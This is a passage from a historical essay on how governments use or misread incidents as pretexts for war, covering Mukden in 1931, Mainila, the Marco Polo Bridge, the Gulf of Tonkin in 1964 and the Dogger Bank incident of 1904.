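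Some reference works still blame the wrong people for the explosion. A Library of Congress summary attributes it to "anti-Japanese activists", although it also says that the Japanese army used the incident as a pretext. A real attack can also serve as a pretext, so the second statement does not tell readers who set off the bomb.

### Which Japanese used a pretext?

Itagaki, Ishiwara and Hanaya clearly used a pretext, since they wanted the occupation and said that the Chinese had attacked when they knew this was false. Shimamoto and Hirata, officers who carried out the attacks, may have been in the plot or may have acted on what others told them. The private soldiers who stormed the barracks probably believed that the Chinese had attacked.

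Even the Kwantung Army's commander, General Shigeru Honjo, is hard to classify. He first heard of the fighting from a newspaper agency at about 11 p.m., then accepted his staff's advice to commit all his forces under existing plans. But the tribunal also found that Kawakami's orders at Fushun had come from the commander-in-chief, which suggests that Honjo knew more than his surprise implies.

The general staff in Tokyo was divided mainly over timing. In June 1931 a group of its section chiefs drew up a policy that allowed about a year for preparing public opinion before any use of force. Some officers knew that the Kwantung Army would not wait. When Shidehara complained about rumours of a plot, the war minister, General Jiro Minami, sent General Yoshitsugu Tatekawa to Mukden to stop it. The IMTFE later identified Tatekawa as the plot's leader in Japan. He arrived on the afternoon of the 18th,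 let the officers take him to an inn, and could hear gunfire when he went to bed. He later told a friend that he had no desire to interfere.

Minami denied at his trial that he had given Tatekawa this order, but the judges did not believe him. On the morning of the 19th he told the cabinet that Japanese troops had returned Chinese fire in "an act of righteous self-defense". He had known of the rumoured plot for days and favoured a forceful settlement. He may have persuaded himself that the Chinese had attacked, but more likely he did not care whether they had.

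The prime minister, Reijiro Wakatsuki, learned of the fighting from Minami between six and seven that morning, and by the afternoon his cabinet had resolved not to let it spread. The Emperor agreed. Almost every day after that, Minami brought the prime minister a map marked with a line that the army would not cross, and the army then crossed it. On 21 September a brigade of 4,000 men entered Manchuria from Korea without the required imperial permission. The next day the cabinet agreed to pay for the move.

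Shidehara's position does not fit any of the terms used so far. He had received confidential reports that the Kwantung Army was gathering troops and ammunition for some purpose, so he had good reason to doubt its story. Yet on 24 September his government announced that Chinese soldiers had destroyed the track. If he did not believe this, he was insincere, but not in order to justify a policy he wanted. He may have been trying to avoid an open break with the army. A minister's false statement can therefore be evidence that he has lost control of events, rather than a pretext for a policy he already wanted.

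The public could not read the consul's telegrams. Newspapers had spent the summer telling readers that only force could solve the "Manchurian Problem", so many people were ready to believe the army. Even in Japan, not everyone did, and the IMTFE noted that a year later the Emperor was asking whether the rumours of a Japanese plot were true.

| Who | Wanted force beforehand? | Knew the Chinese had not attacked? | Best description |
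|---|---|---|---|
| Itagaki, Ishiwara, Hanaya | Yes | Yes | Staged incident used as a pretext |
| General staff | Many did, but some preferred to wait | Some did | Pretext for those who knew |
| Minami | Yes | He had been warned of a plot | Probably a pretext |
| Cabinet | No | It had been warned of a plot | Repeated a claim it had reason to doubt |
| Public | Increasingly | No | Honest or motivated misperception |

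Historians disagree about how much the gap between the army and the cabinet mattered. Sadako Ogata, in *Defiance in Manchuria* (1964), stressed how often the officers on the ground disobeyed Tokyo. James Crowley thought that the soldiers and civilian leaders shared broad aims, and James Weland argued that senior commanders quietly allowed their juniors to go ahead and endorsed the result once it had succeeded. The cabinet's decision to pay for the Korean brigade partly supports Crowley and Weland. The ministers could not stop the army, but they could have refused it money or resigned. By paying, they took on some of the responsibility for the occupation. But the payment reflects their weakness after 18 September and does not show that they had wanted to occupy Manchuria before then.

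The differences also limited what an outsider could have achieved by proving that the Chinese were innocent. Itagaki already knew they were. Shidehara suspected it, but he needed power over the army more than evidence. Only the public, and perhaps some of the officers, might have changed their minds on learning the truth.

### The Lytton Commission and Japan's reply

The League of Nations sent a commission under the British Earl of Lytton to investigate. Its report, published in October 1932, found that an explosion had taken place on or near the railway, but that the damage could not justify military action. It also found that the Japanese had a careful plan for possible hostilities and carried it out with "swiftness and precision", while the Chinese had no plan to attack at that time or place. The commission concluded that the Japanese operations "cannot be regarded as measures of legitimate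 self-defence".

The report did not say who had set off the explosion, and it conceded that the Japanese officers at the scene "may have thought they were acting in self-defence". Japan later quoted this concession, which also appears in a newspaper summary of the time, *Manchurian Dispute*, so Japan did not invent it.

The commission's allowance was reasonable in 1932, when it had no confession, though it looks too generous now because some of the officers on the spot had arranged the explosion themselves. It may even have been right about some of the men involved. Most importantly, it did not contradict the finding on self-defence. An officer can sincerely believe he is under attack and still do far more than an attack would justify, so the commission could rule on the operations without deciding what anyone had believed.

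In the League of Nations' *Observations of the Japanese Government on the Report of the Commission* (1932), Japan tried to use the commission's admission that the officers at Mukden might have believed they were defending themselves to justify their actions. It cited diplomatic notes on the 1928 Kellogg–Briand Pact, a treaty renouncing war, in which several governments had insisted that each state must judge for itself when it needs to act in self-defence. Japan argued that only the officers on the spot could make that judgment at Mukden.

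This argument fails because the commission had said only that it could not rule out an honest belief. Japan treated this as a finding that the belief existed, and then as if the belief made the attack lawful. By that standard, any army could legally start a war as long as nobody could prove what its officers were thinking.

The *Observations* also used the American statesman Daniel Webster's definition of self-defence, which requires a danger so urgent that it leaves no choice of means and no moment to deliberate. The events of that night do not fit this definition, because at least an hour passed between the explosion and the main attacks, and Itagaki used some of that time to reject a Japanese diplomat's offer to negotiate.

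The reply made a better point about troop numbers. It counted 10,400 Japanese troops along the railway against 220,000 Chinese in Manchuria, and 1,500 against 15,000 at Mukden. A force so badly outnumbered would need to prepare for an emergency and strike quickly if one came. The commission also relied on a general order telling Chinese troops to avoid force, which did not prove that every Chinese soldier had obeyed it. These were fair objections to parts of the commission's reasoning, but they do not explain Fushun. Chang Hsueh-liang's behaviour also makes a planned Chinese attack hard to believe. He was in Peking that evening and, according to Nish's *Lytton Commission in Manchuria, 1931–1932*, responded to the news from Mukden by ordering his troops to put away their weapons and not to retaliate.

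Japan also had some reason to object to the way the commission introduced the incident. The commission's chapter on it, preserved in a Japanese version as the Political Affairs Bureau's *Summary of incident happened in Manchuria on and after September 18, 1931*, begins with the political mood in Japan. It says that discontent in the army, falling prices and a new nationalist movement had been preparing the public for a "positive policy" in Manchuria. The Japanese government answered that a trade depression was not needed to explain why a country would repel an armed attack. This is correct as far as it goes, because a warlike public mood makes it easier to win support for an aggressive policy but does not show that anybody had adopted one.

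In February 1933, the League's Assembly adopted a report based largely on Lytton's findings. Japan's delegate told the Assembly that his government could not accept the report (Matsuoka, 1933, *Mr. Matsuoka's Final Address, after the Voting*). Japan gave notice the next month that it was leaving the League.

### Mainila and the Marco Polo Bridge

The shelling of Mainila, a Soviet village near the Finnish border, was also staged, but here the top leadership probably took part. On 26 November 1939 Moscow claimed that Finnish artillery had killed four Soviet soldiers there and demanded that Finland pull its troops back from the border. Finland denied firing, offered to withdraw if the Soviets did the same, and proposed a joint investigation. The Soviet Union instead renounced its non-aggression treaty with Finland and invaded on 30 November.

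The Finnish commander had earlier moved his artillery too far back to hit the village. After the Soviet archives opened, the Russian historian Pavel Aptekar found that the daily reports of the units in the area did not record the losses Moscow had claimed. There is also good evidence that the policy came before the incident. Moscow had been demanding Finnish territory for weeks and had an invasion force in place. By 1 December it had produced a puppet Finnish government with its own programme, which it could hardly have put together in the five days after a surprise attack. It is therefore much closer to the truth to say that the Soviet Union used a pretext than to say the same of Japan in 1931, because no Soviet cabinet was trying to stop the war, as Japan's had.

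Unlike the Mukden incident, the clash at the Marco Polo Bridge in July 1937 does not look planned, given the confusion of the first night. A League committee report reproduced by the State Department found that at the start of July neither side had given any sign of a dispute that they could not settle peacefully. It put the Japanese garrison in northern China at about 7,000 men. The small number proves little by itself, since the Kwantung Army had also been heavily outnumbered in 1931.

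The evidence that the clash was used as a pretext comes from what happened afterwards. On 11 July local commanders agreed on a settlement. The same day the cabinet in Tokyo approved sending large reinforcements, and within weeks the two countries were at war. Some Japanese officers saw the clash as a chance to strike a decisive blow against the Chinese government. Ishiwara, who had helped to stage the Mukden incident, was now a senior planner on the general staff. He argued against widening the war because he feared that Japan would get stuck in China, but he lost the argument, partly to officers who had learned from his success at Mukden.

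So an unplanned clash can still become a pretext, and a judge who finds that nobody staged it must still ask who used it and when each person began to want the larger policy. Some Japanese officers had wanted to control northern China before the shots at the bridge, while others may have come to favour war only as the fighting grew. For the second group, the clash was a cause of the policy, even if they later exaggerated it in public.

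### What counts as evidence of a prior policy

The best place to start looking for a policy wanted beforehand is a document, dated before the incident, that says what its author wants to do and not merely what he might have to do. Ishiwara's memorandum qualifies because it recommended creating an opportunity for war. The author must also have been able to influence the decision or to force it on others, as two staff officers did in Manchuria.

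The positions of troops and supplies can show that people had begun to act on a plan. At Mukden the army secretly installed two heavy guns in its compound on 10 September and later used them to bombard the airfield. But Itagaki said they were a precaution against a much larger Chinese army, and the guns alone could not prove that he was lying. Kawakami's request for a train was much more revealing because it specified a date, and someone preparing for an enemy attack does not usually know which evening it will happen.

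Texts written in advance, such as proclamations for a new government or the resolution American officials drafted before the Gulf of Tonkin incident, are also useful evidence. They show that somebody had thought about how to use an occasion, though a careful government may draft a text it hopes never to need. The same caution applies to money. In August 1931 an officer on the general staff left a large sum with a friend in Tokyo and drew on it over the following days. The money is good evidence only because, after the explosion, he smiled and agreed that he had accomplished what he had planned in Manchuria.

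Refusing to negotiate before anyone could have checked the facts can also help distinguish a pretext from a misreading. Itagaki rejected negotiation at a time when an officer who honestly believed the Chinese had attacked would at least have wanted to know how large the attack was.

The most common mistake is to treat a war plan found in the archives as proof of a pretext. Japan was right when it told the Lytton Commission that any army stationed beside a stronger one would prepare for a sudden attack. The US Navy had likewise considered attacking the Philippines before the *Maine* exploded, but that does not show that it used the explosion as an excuse. Nearly every army has war plans, including many armies whose governments want peace, so a judge would expect to find one whether or not the leaders were honest. Kawakami's knowledge of the date is better evidence of a pretext than the Kwantung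 Army's plan for fighting the Chinese, because an honest army could have had such a plan but could not have known the date.

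## What American leaders knew in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis

The officers who arranged the explosion at Mukden knew that their story was false. It is harder to tell what American leaders knew on 4 August 1964, when two destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them. Nearly all historians now think there were no boats. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam that day, and on 7 August Congress passed a resolution that he later cited as authority for a much larger war. To judge whether he and his advisers were honest, we need to know which reports each of them had received when they acted.

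### Secret raids and a real attack

In 1964 South Vietnamese crews were secretly raiding the North Vietnamese coast under an American programme called OPLAN 34A. Americans planned the raids and trained the crews but did not go with them. The fullest account of the intelligence in this crisis is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, by Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The agency published the study in a classified journal in 2001 and released it to the public in 2005. According to Hanyok, the planners hoped the raids would persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgents in the South. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought the programme was too limited to have much effect.

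American destroyers carrying a van full of listening equipment sailed the same coast on Desoto patrols, which were meant partly to stimulate North Vietnamese reactions and record them. The patrols collected information that the raiders could use, but the two programmes had separate commanders who did not plan missions together. On the night of 30 July raiders shelled two islands, and on the morning of 1 August the destroyer *Maddox* was nine miles from one of them. Officials in Washington had not considered that the North Vietnamese might connect the ship with the raids.

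On the afternoon of 2 August, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats chased the *Maddox*. Intercepted messages had warned Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, and his ship fired three warning shots before the boats opened fire. But the Johnson administration insisted that the North Vietnamese had fired first. The *Maddox* and aircraft from a carrier damaged all three boats and killed four sailors on one of them. The *Maddox* was hit by a single bullet.

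The intercepts also suggested that North Vietnam's commanders had lost control of their boats. Naval headquarters in Haiphong wrote an order not to fight by day, and about two hours later another base sent the order to attack. The first order went out late, and the boats attacked anyway. McNamara later said that he and his colleagues had thought a local commander might have acted on impulse. A North Vietnamese general and military historian said in 1997 that one had, according to notes to a Johnson telephone call published by Historians Against the War.

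Johnson sent a protest note and did not order an air strike, although his ambassador in Saigon complained that doing nothing would make the United States seem to flinch. He also knew why the boats had come. The morning after the battle, McNamara told him by telephone that the raids undoubtedly "had bearing on it", according to a tape quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute. In its note, the United States still warned Hanoi against "any further unprovoked military action". That night raiders shelled a North Vietnamese radar station, and Hanoi protested that the destroyers had taken part.

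### The night of 4 August

At 6:15 p.m. on 4 August, Gulf time, a Marine listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam warned that the North Vietnamese might be planning an operation against the patrol that night. A second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, had joined the *Maddox*, and both crews expected a fight. The night was stormy, and each ship had a radar that wasn't working.

From about 8 p.m. objects appeared on the radar screens and vanished. At 9:34 one seemed to rush towards the *Maddox* and then turn away, as a boat does after launching a torpedo. But it turned at 6,200 yards, and North Vietnamese crews were supposed to launch from within 1,000. The destroyers opened fire at 9:40. Over the next two hours the *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds at what seemed to be as many as thirteen boats, and the ships swerved to avoid more than twenty suspected torpedoes.

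Only the *Maddox*'s sonar had picked up torpedoes. Herrick and his officers eventually realised that the sounds were the noise of the ship's own propellers, reflected off its rudders during sharp turns. The targets also disappeared as soon as they were hit, whereas the real boats on 2 August had stayed afloat after several hits. A few sailors thought they had seen a torpedo's wake or a boat's lights, but James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who flew low over the sea for more than 90 minutes, saw no boats.

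In a message that reached Washington at 1:27 p.m. local time, Herrick said that many of the contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful", blamed freak weather and overeager sonar operators, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. People often quote this message without the one he sent about 80 minutes later, in which he said he was certain that the first ambush was genuine and reported that witnesses had seen the lights of a boat. Herrick told his superiors that most of the battle was doubtful, but he never told them that there had been no attack.

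### What reached Washington, and when

The table gives Washington time, which was eleven hours behind the Gulf. Hanyok's study gives a few Washington times an hour too early because it converts them as if the city had been on standard time. The table corrects these where he also gives Greenwich time.

| Washington time | What happened | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
| 7:15 a.m. | Phu Bai warns of a possible operation against the patrol | Herrick by 7:40, and the Pentagon at about the same time |
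| 9:12 | McNamara telephones Johnson about unidentified vessels near the *Maddox* | McNamara and Johnson |
| 9:55 | McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk discuss retaliation | McNamara and Rusk, with Johnson's views |
| 10:40 | The destroyers open fire | The Pentagon soon afterwards |
| 10:40 | Phu Bai reports that a tug is towing the torpedo boat named in its warning | The NSA, but no record shows that McNamara or Johnson read it |
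| 1:27 p.m. | Herrick doubts most of the contacts | Admiral Ulysses Sharp in Hawaii, and the Pentagon |
| About 2:00 | Johnson has approved a strike, by Hanyok's account | Johnson and McNamara |
| 2:48 | Herrick is certain about the first ambush | Sharp |
| 3:33 | The NSA issues a translation in which North Vietnam says it "sacrificed two ships" | McNamara and Sharp by late afternoon |
| 4:08 | McNamara asks Sharp whether there might have been no attack | McNamara and Sharp |
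| 5:23 | Sharp tells the Pentagon that the translation settles the matter | McNamara, who lets the strike go ahead |
| 9:30 | An NSA report says the boats in the first warning were not involved, but blames others | The agency's customers, though nobody knows whether Johnson read it |
| 11:36 | Johnson announces the strike on television | The public |

The earliest records show that American leaders had decided how to respond to an attack, but not that they expected the report of one to be false. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1964) places a call between Rusk and McNamara about 45 minutes before the destroyers fired a shot. McNamara said the president was very concerned about what further retaliation to take, and he wanted to go beyond the boats and "pick out a target of our own". A Defense Department chronology records that from 9:25 his group was looking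 through target folders that included airfields, bridges and factories. This planning looks bad for the administration, but a careful government might have done the same, because there had been a real attack two days earlier and there was now a warning of another.

At 4:08 McNamara asked Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, whether there might have been no attack. Sharp conceded a "slight possibility" and advised him to hold the strike until they had something definite. McNamara left the order in force but agreed to wait. This private conversation is some of the best evidence that McNamara was sincere, because he had little reason to ask if he did not care whether the attack was real.

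The check was weak, however. Just before 5 p.m., McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, decided that the attack had occurred. They had five reasons: a searchlight on the *Turner Joy*, the lights of a boat, an intercept about firing at two American aircraft, an intercept about two lost boats, and Sharp's own judgement. Both intercepts came from the same NSA translation, and Sharp relied on it too, telling the Pentagon that it "pins it down better than anything so far". So three of the five reasons depended largely on one document.

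McNamara also stopped looking once he had an answer that allowed the strike to proceed. Herrick had asked for a daylight search for wreckage, and it was not yet dawn in the Gulf. The first planes took off at about 11:30 p.m. Washington time, well after sunrise there, so a search of a few hours might not have delayed the strike much.

### How the intelligence went wrong

Marines at the Phu Bai listening post made the first mistake when they added a target to an intercepted North Vietnamese order. The part they had caught, which was only the beginning, told three boats to make ready for "military operations" but named no target. The Vietnamese phrase can also mean a long voyage. Another listening post, at San Miguel in the Philippines, translated the same message as an instruction to refuel a torpedo boat damaged on 2 August. But San Miguel's version was marked as less urgent and went out two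 hours after the shooting had stopped.

As the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that the damaged boat was under tow, which effectively withdrew its warning. In its report that night, the NSA accepted that none of the three boats had attacked. It then suggested that boats from another base, Quang Khe, might have done so. The boats usually stationed there carried no torpedoes, and Hanyok calculated that they would have had to travel far above their top speed to arrive in time.

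The translation that convinced Sharp was worse, because NSA analysts had made it by joining two messages intercepted at San Miguel and changing "comrades" to "ships". In the first message, the North Vietnamese said that they had fired at two planes and "sacrificed two comrades", which matches their losses on 2 August. In the second, which had its own serial number, they reported an enemy aircraft falling into the sea, but they had probably seen American flares. The Vietnamese words for "comrades" and "ships" look nothing alike, and nobody can now explain the change because the Vietnamese text is missing from the agency's archive.

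The time of the first message should also have raised doubts. A North Vietnamese clerk logged it at 10:42 p.m. Gulf time, about an hour after the destroyers opened fire and nearly an hour before they stopped. Someone had to write and encode it first, and probably relay its contents from elsewhere, so the information was about as old as the supposed battle or older. The NSA left the time off its translation, so readers in Washington saw only that it had arrived after the fighting and took it for a report on how the fighting had gone.

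Some accounts of Hanyok's study claim more than it does. The History News Network reprinted a New York Times report, written before the study's release, that Hanyok had found "altered intercept times". The released text says that analysts omitted the times, not that they altered them. The Naval Institute's article says that some intercepts were falsified, but Hanyok writes explicitly that nobody manufactured evidence.

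The people who produced the translation were tired and inexperienced. There were fewer than ten of them, working shifts of twelve to sixteen hours, and some of the linguists had left language school only a year or two before. One later recalled that they could not tell whether the message was about that night's events. They decided it was, because the interception time fitted, and Hanyok compares that decision to tossing a coin.

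What the agency did in the following weeks is harder to excuse. On 6 August it issued a summary in which it claimed that the intercepts proved "irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had fought the destroyers. It quoted one message as a report that a squadron commander had met the enemy, but the original was an instruction to a boat about what to do when it met the enemy. Hanyok counted 59 intelligence reports bearing on 4 August. The NSA used only six of them in the chronology of the crisis it compiled in October, and all six seemed to show hostile intent.

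The reports omitted from the chronology described the towing and refuelling of damaged boats, and some included instructions for North Vietnamese crews to stay away from the Americans. The chronology also left out that the listeners heard no orders to attack on 4 August and detected no radar from attacking boats, although they had picked up orders and tracking reports all day during the battle of 2 August. On 6 August a North Vietnamese station sent out a summary of recent combat that described fighting on 2 and 5 August but none on the 4th.

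### The dispute inside the NSA

Days after the agency released Hanyok's study, its director of policy, Louis Giles, wrote a rebuttal, the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). Giles accepted that there had been no attack and found it convincing that analysts had merged two messages. But he denied that the agency had skewed the evidence or kept it from the administration. He said the October chronology was an internal history with very few readers. The ordinary reports had gone to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and others, and Johnson himself had heard about the uncertainty over "comrades" and "boats". Giles also argued that the strike was based mainly on the sailors' reports. He quoted McNamara telling a Senate committee in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor".

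*A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (Hanyok, 2006) showed that Senator Stuart Symington, not McNamara, had spoken the quoted words. McNamara had only agreed with them after a hostile round of questions. The telephone transcripts from 4 August are better evidence than testimony given three and a half years later, and in them Sharp hesitates until he has the translation. Giles had some support, since McNamara also said in 1968 that he would have reached the same conclusion without the intercepts. But McNamara was guessing about what he would have done, at a time when it suited him to play down a document that senators were attacking.

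Hanyok was also more convincing about the missing papers. Giles suggested that the agency might have destroyed them under its normal rules for raw intercepts. Hanyok answered that they were numbered reports and their attachments, which the agency normally kept, and that they were the only such items from the crisis that were missing.

Giles and Hanyok were each partly right about the chronology. Giles said it was for internal use only, but Hanyok found an August 1964 memorandum proposing a joint review by the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and congressional investigators later received material from the chronology that misled them. The NSA finished it in October, however, so it cannot have misled Johnson in August. Giles also argues convincingly that some of the uncertainty reached Johnson, who recalled in his memoirs that experts had told him "two comrades" could mean two boats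 or two men. Hanyok rightly replies that this explanation was bad Vietnamese, but the experts who gave it to Johnson did not hide the doubt from him.

Giles is also right that Phu Bai's first warning was prudent. Commanders would rather have a false alarm than no alarm, and Hanyok concedes that Phu Bai's interpretation was not totally unfounded after 2 August. The agency failed by letting the warning stand after Phu Bai had in effect cancelled it.

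The two men disagreed most about motive, where the evidence is thin. Hanyok thought the selection was deliberate, but he found no document ordering it and rejected the idea that the administration had demanded it. He concluded that the officials believed the attack had happened and explained away whatever did not fit. According to the New York Times report, they were covering up earlier mistakes. That is possible, but the released study does not present it as established.

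### A resolution already drafted

The administration had a policy before the incident. In June 1964 Assistant Secretary of State William Bundy drafted a congressional resolution that would let the president send forces to defend any country in Southeast Asia against communist aggression or subversion. The president would decide how serious the threat was and what to do about it. Johnson held the draft back because he was running for election as a moderate and feared it would spoil that image. Military planners were also working on a list of 98 bombing targets in North Vietnam.

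Johnson therefore wanted the authority before August but did not want the political damage of asking for it. The reported attack removed that difficulty. His Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, was calling him soft, and striking back would let him look firm without looking reckless. Hanyok cites other historians who suggest that Johnson decided to revive the resolution as soon as he heard the first warning. If so, he was planning to use an attack before he had any report of one, but he could still have believed the report when it came.

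On 6 August Senator Wayne Morse of Oregon asked McNamara whether the raids might have provoked the North Vietnamese. McNamara answered that the Navy had played no part in any South Vietnamese actions and did not know of any, "if there were any". He had told Johnson the opposite three days before, and commanders had warned the destroyers to keep clear of the raiders' area. The next day Congress passed the resolution, which authorised the president to take "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and to prevent further aggression. Johnson joked that it was like Grandma's nightshirt, because it covered everything. The House had voted 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2, with Morse voting against.

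Most members of Congress were honestly mistaken about the attack. They were also mistaken about whether the United States had provoked it, because McNamara had misled them on that point.

McNamara left one more raid out of his answers to the Senate in 1968. While the destroyers were firing on 4 August, South Vietnamese boats were heading up the coast to shell another island, and the Joint Chiefs approved an urgent order to call them back. McNamara told the Senate that the last raid before the reported attack had taken place the previous night.

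Still, Johnson did not take every excuse for war. The real attack of 2 August gave him a much better one, with intercepted radio orders and a bullet hole as evidence, and he did not retaliate. In September the crews of two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. The military prepared another strike, but a search found no wreckage and Johnson took no action. The September case is weaker evidence, since he already had his resolution from Congress. He did not escalate again until February 1965, after an attack on the American base at Pleiku.

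### Deception, honest error or a useful error

The theory that the administration arranged the whole incident fits the evidence badly, though a HistoryNet review notes how long people have believed it. The commander on the spot cabled his doubts to Washington within two hours, which people who had staged an attack would not have allowed.

Other writers accept that the first report was a mistake but accuse the leaders of using it dishonestly. H. R. McMaster, an Army officer and historian, wrote in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that Johnson and McNamara deceived the public and Congress with a questionable report to help Johnson win the election. The Naval Institute's article puts most of the blame on McNamara. Its case that he lied about the raids is strong, because it rests on a recording of him from 3 August and his testimony to Congress on the 6th. But it treats this as evidence that he also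 lied about the attack, which does not follow, as the Soviet lies about Flight 007 showed.

ZNetwork's *Pushing LBJ Into War* claims that McNamara kept Herrick's doubts from Johnson. If this were true, Johnson would have acted on an honest error. But Hanyok writes, without citing a source, that Johnson demanded verification because people in his administration had begun to express doubts. Johnson's memory of the "two comrades" discussion also suggests that he knew of some uncertainty, but it does not show that he had heard about Herrick's message.

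The historian Edwin Moïse, the strongest advocate of the view that the error was honest, interviewed participants on both sides. He concluded in *Tonkin Gulf and the Escalation of the Vietnam War* (1996) that there was no attack and that the original report was a genuine mistake. The revised edition (2019) adds that almost everyone on the two ships believed they were under attack. Edward Marolda, whose official Navy history had accepted the attack in 1986, has since praised the revised edition as definitive, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's publisher page for the book.

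Moïse is convincing that the mistake at sea was genuine, but that does not settle what happened in Washington. He places the mistake in the context of both sides' preparations for a larger war, and according to Kirkus Reviews, he thinks the incidents did not really cause that war. Hanyok comes closest to the third verdict, that the leaders welcomed an error because it was useful. He writes that the administration may not have exactly lied, but it was not exactly honest either, even in its own deliberations.

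The verdicts are compatible because they apply to different people. The crews made an honest mistake. They had received a warning, their radar was faulty, and the night was stormy. They kept reporting what they saw even when it cast doubt on their own account. Fear may have contributed, but they would probably have made the same mistake without it.

The Marines at Phu Bai were also honestly mistaken. They expected another attack and read one into an incomplete message, as Jervis would predict. The analysts at NSA headquarters began similarly on 4 August, when they chose one reading of a message although they could not tell what it referred to. Their later summaries look like the product of motivated misperception, because they seem to have believed in the attack, and they protected that belief by leaving out most of the evidence against it. None of this was a pretext, since nothing suggests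 that they wanted a war.

McNamara deceived Congress about the raids, but his belief in the attack itself was most likely a motivated misperception, because he asked the right question in private and then accepted weak evidence for the convenient answer. His later statements fit this. According to HistoryNet, he still thought in 1995 that an attack was probable, and he did not write that there had been none until 1999. By then he had nothing to gain from defending the claim except his reputation, though that can be a powerful motive.

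Johnson probably believed the attack had happened when he ordered the strike, and the belief suited him. His case therefore also looks like motivated misperception, though we can be less confident than about McNamara because we have fewer records of what Johnson heard that afternoon. Within days he was saying that the sailors had been "shooting at flying fish". He did not tell Congress about this doubt, and he kept relying on the resolution. By then, the attack had become much more like a pretext.

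### What was in the files and what was in the president's mind

The declassified papers do not prove that Washington knew there had been no attack. The report that the damaged boat was under tow existed at 10:40 a.m., almost seven hours before McNamara released the strike, but it was one of many reports, and no record shows that he saw it. Giles quotes an NSA manager who said that officials "downtown" received all the intercepts, but the manager did not say that McNamara or Johnson read them.

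American leaders in 1964 also had a much smaller file of reports than historians use now. Hanyok's 59 reports date from 3 to 6 August, so some did not exist when Johnson spoke on television. The NSA did not ask its listening posts for all their intercepts until the evening of 6 August, and the posts issued many of their translations two to four days after the crisis. The famous figure of 90 percent is the share of material that the agency left out of a history in October. It is evidence about the agency's honesty, but it is almost no help in establishing what Johnson had read on 4 August.

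It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of assuming that a leader did not know something because no document shows that he did. Without the telephone tapes, we would have no proof that McNamara had told Johnson how the raids led to the first attack. Someone may have told Johnson about Herrick's doubts in an unrecorded conversation.

A leader can also be responsible for information he never receives. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled years later that officials knew the Navy's reports were bad but had orders to give the facts without commenting on the quality of the evidence. Cline said that Johnson "did not like to deal with uncertainties." Cline had reason to present himself as a doubter, so his account calls for some caution. If Cline was right, Johnson was partly responsible for his own ignorance on 4 August, because his staff had learned not to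 bring him the doubts that might have stopped the strike.

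## How leaders treat doubts and corrections, from Dogger Bank to Iraq

Johnson may have heard few doubts on 4 August 1964. Other leaders were told of doubts plainly, and their responses are some of the best evidence of whether they believed their own story. If a belief is the real reason for a policy, the policy should change when the belief turns out to be false.

### The Russian fleet at Dogger Bank

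In October 1904 Russia was at war with Japan, and Vice-Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky was taking a fleet from the Baltic to the Far East. Russian agents had sent him many reports that torpedo boats might attack him on the way. While he was taking on coal off the northern tip of Denmark, he heard about suspicious vessels near Norway, and the captain of a transport told him of four torpedo boats that showed only a single light at the masthead. He sailed a day early. He had no way to check any of these warnings, according to the international inquiry's report (translated in the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*, 1905).

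The most damaging warning Rozhestvensky received came from one of his own ships. The transport *Kamchatka* had fallen behind with engine trouble, and at about 8 p.m. on 21 October it met a Swedish vessel and some others and fired on them. At 8:45 its captain radioed that the ship was "attacked on all sides by torpedo boats". Rozhestvensky, about 50 miles ahead, calculated that the attackers could reach him at about 1 a.m. and told his ships to watch for them.

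At about that time his division met about thirty steam trawlers from Hull, fishing with their proper lights on. The fishermen's leader sent up a green rocket to tell the other boats which side to trawl on. Lookouts on the Russian flagship then saw a vessel about two miles away that seemed to be unlit and heading towards them. In the searchlight they took it for a torpedo boat, and the admiral ordered his ships to fire.

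Almost at once the searchlight picked out a small boat ahead, plainly a trawler. The flagship turned its beam upwards, and the admiral signalled to his ships not to fire on trawlers. But the lookouts had seen another suspicious shape on the other side, and the firing went on for ten or twelve minutes. The Russians killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank the trawler *Crane* and damaged five others. They also hit their own cruiser *Aurora*, killing its chaplain. The commissioners suspected that the *Aurora*, seen from behind and apparently unlit, was the "torpedo boat" the Russians had first fired at.

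Dogger Bank is the clearest case of honest error because the Russians had nothing to gain from it. Britain was Japan's ally, and a Russian admiral on his way to fight Japan had good reason to avoid a second war, with Britain. He tried to protect the trawlers as soon as he recognised one, which an officer looking for an excuse would not have done. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* describes the Russians as firing "under a misapprehension". The crews were certainly afraid, but nobody on board had a motive to believe they were under attack.

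They could still have avoided the mistake. Another Russian division, under Admiral Fölkersam, had passed the same fishing fleet a little earlier with the same standing orders. It shone a searchlight on the nearest trawlers, saw that they were harmless and sailed on. Most of the commissioners found that there had been no torpedo boats nearby and that opening fire was "not justifiable".

The Russians resisted correction after Dogger Bank. Some fishermen had reported a torpedo boat in the area, and Rozhestvensky argued that it must have been Japanese. The fleet kept quiet about the damage to the *Aurora*, which the British discovered from an intercepted radio message, and no officer from the ship appeared before the commission. The Russian commissioner rejected the majority's finding and maintained that hostile vessels had provoked the firing. Stubbornness and concealment don't prove that leaders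 used an incident as a pretext, since the Russians showed both after what was a misreading.

The Russian government acted more sensibly than it argued. It never quite admitted that there had been no enemy ships for its admiral to fire at, but it behaved as if it knew this. It accepted the inquiry, had Rozhestvensky leave some of his officers behind in Spain, and paid £66,000 in compensation.

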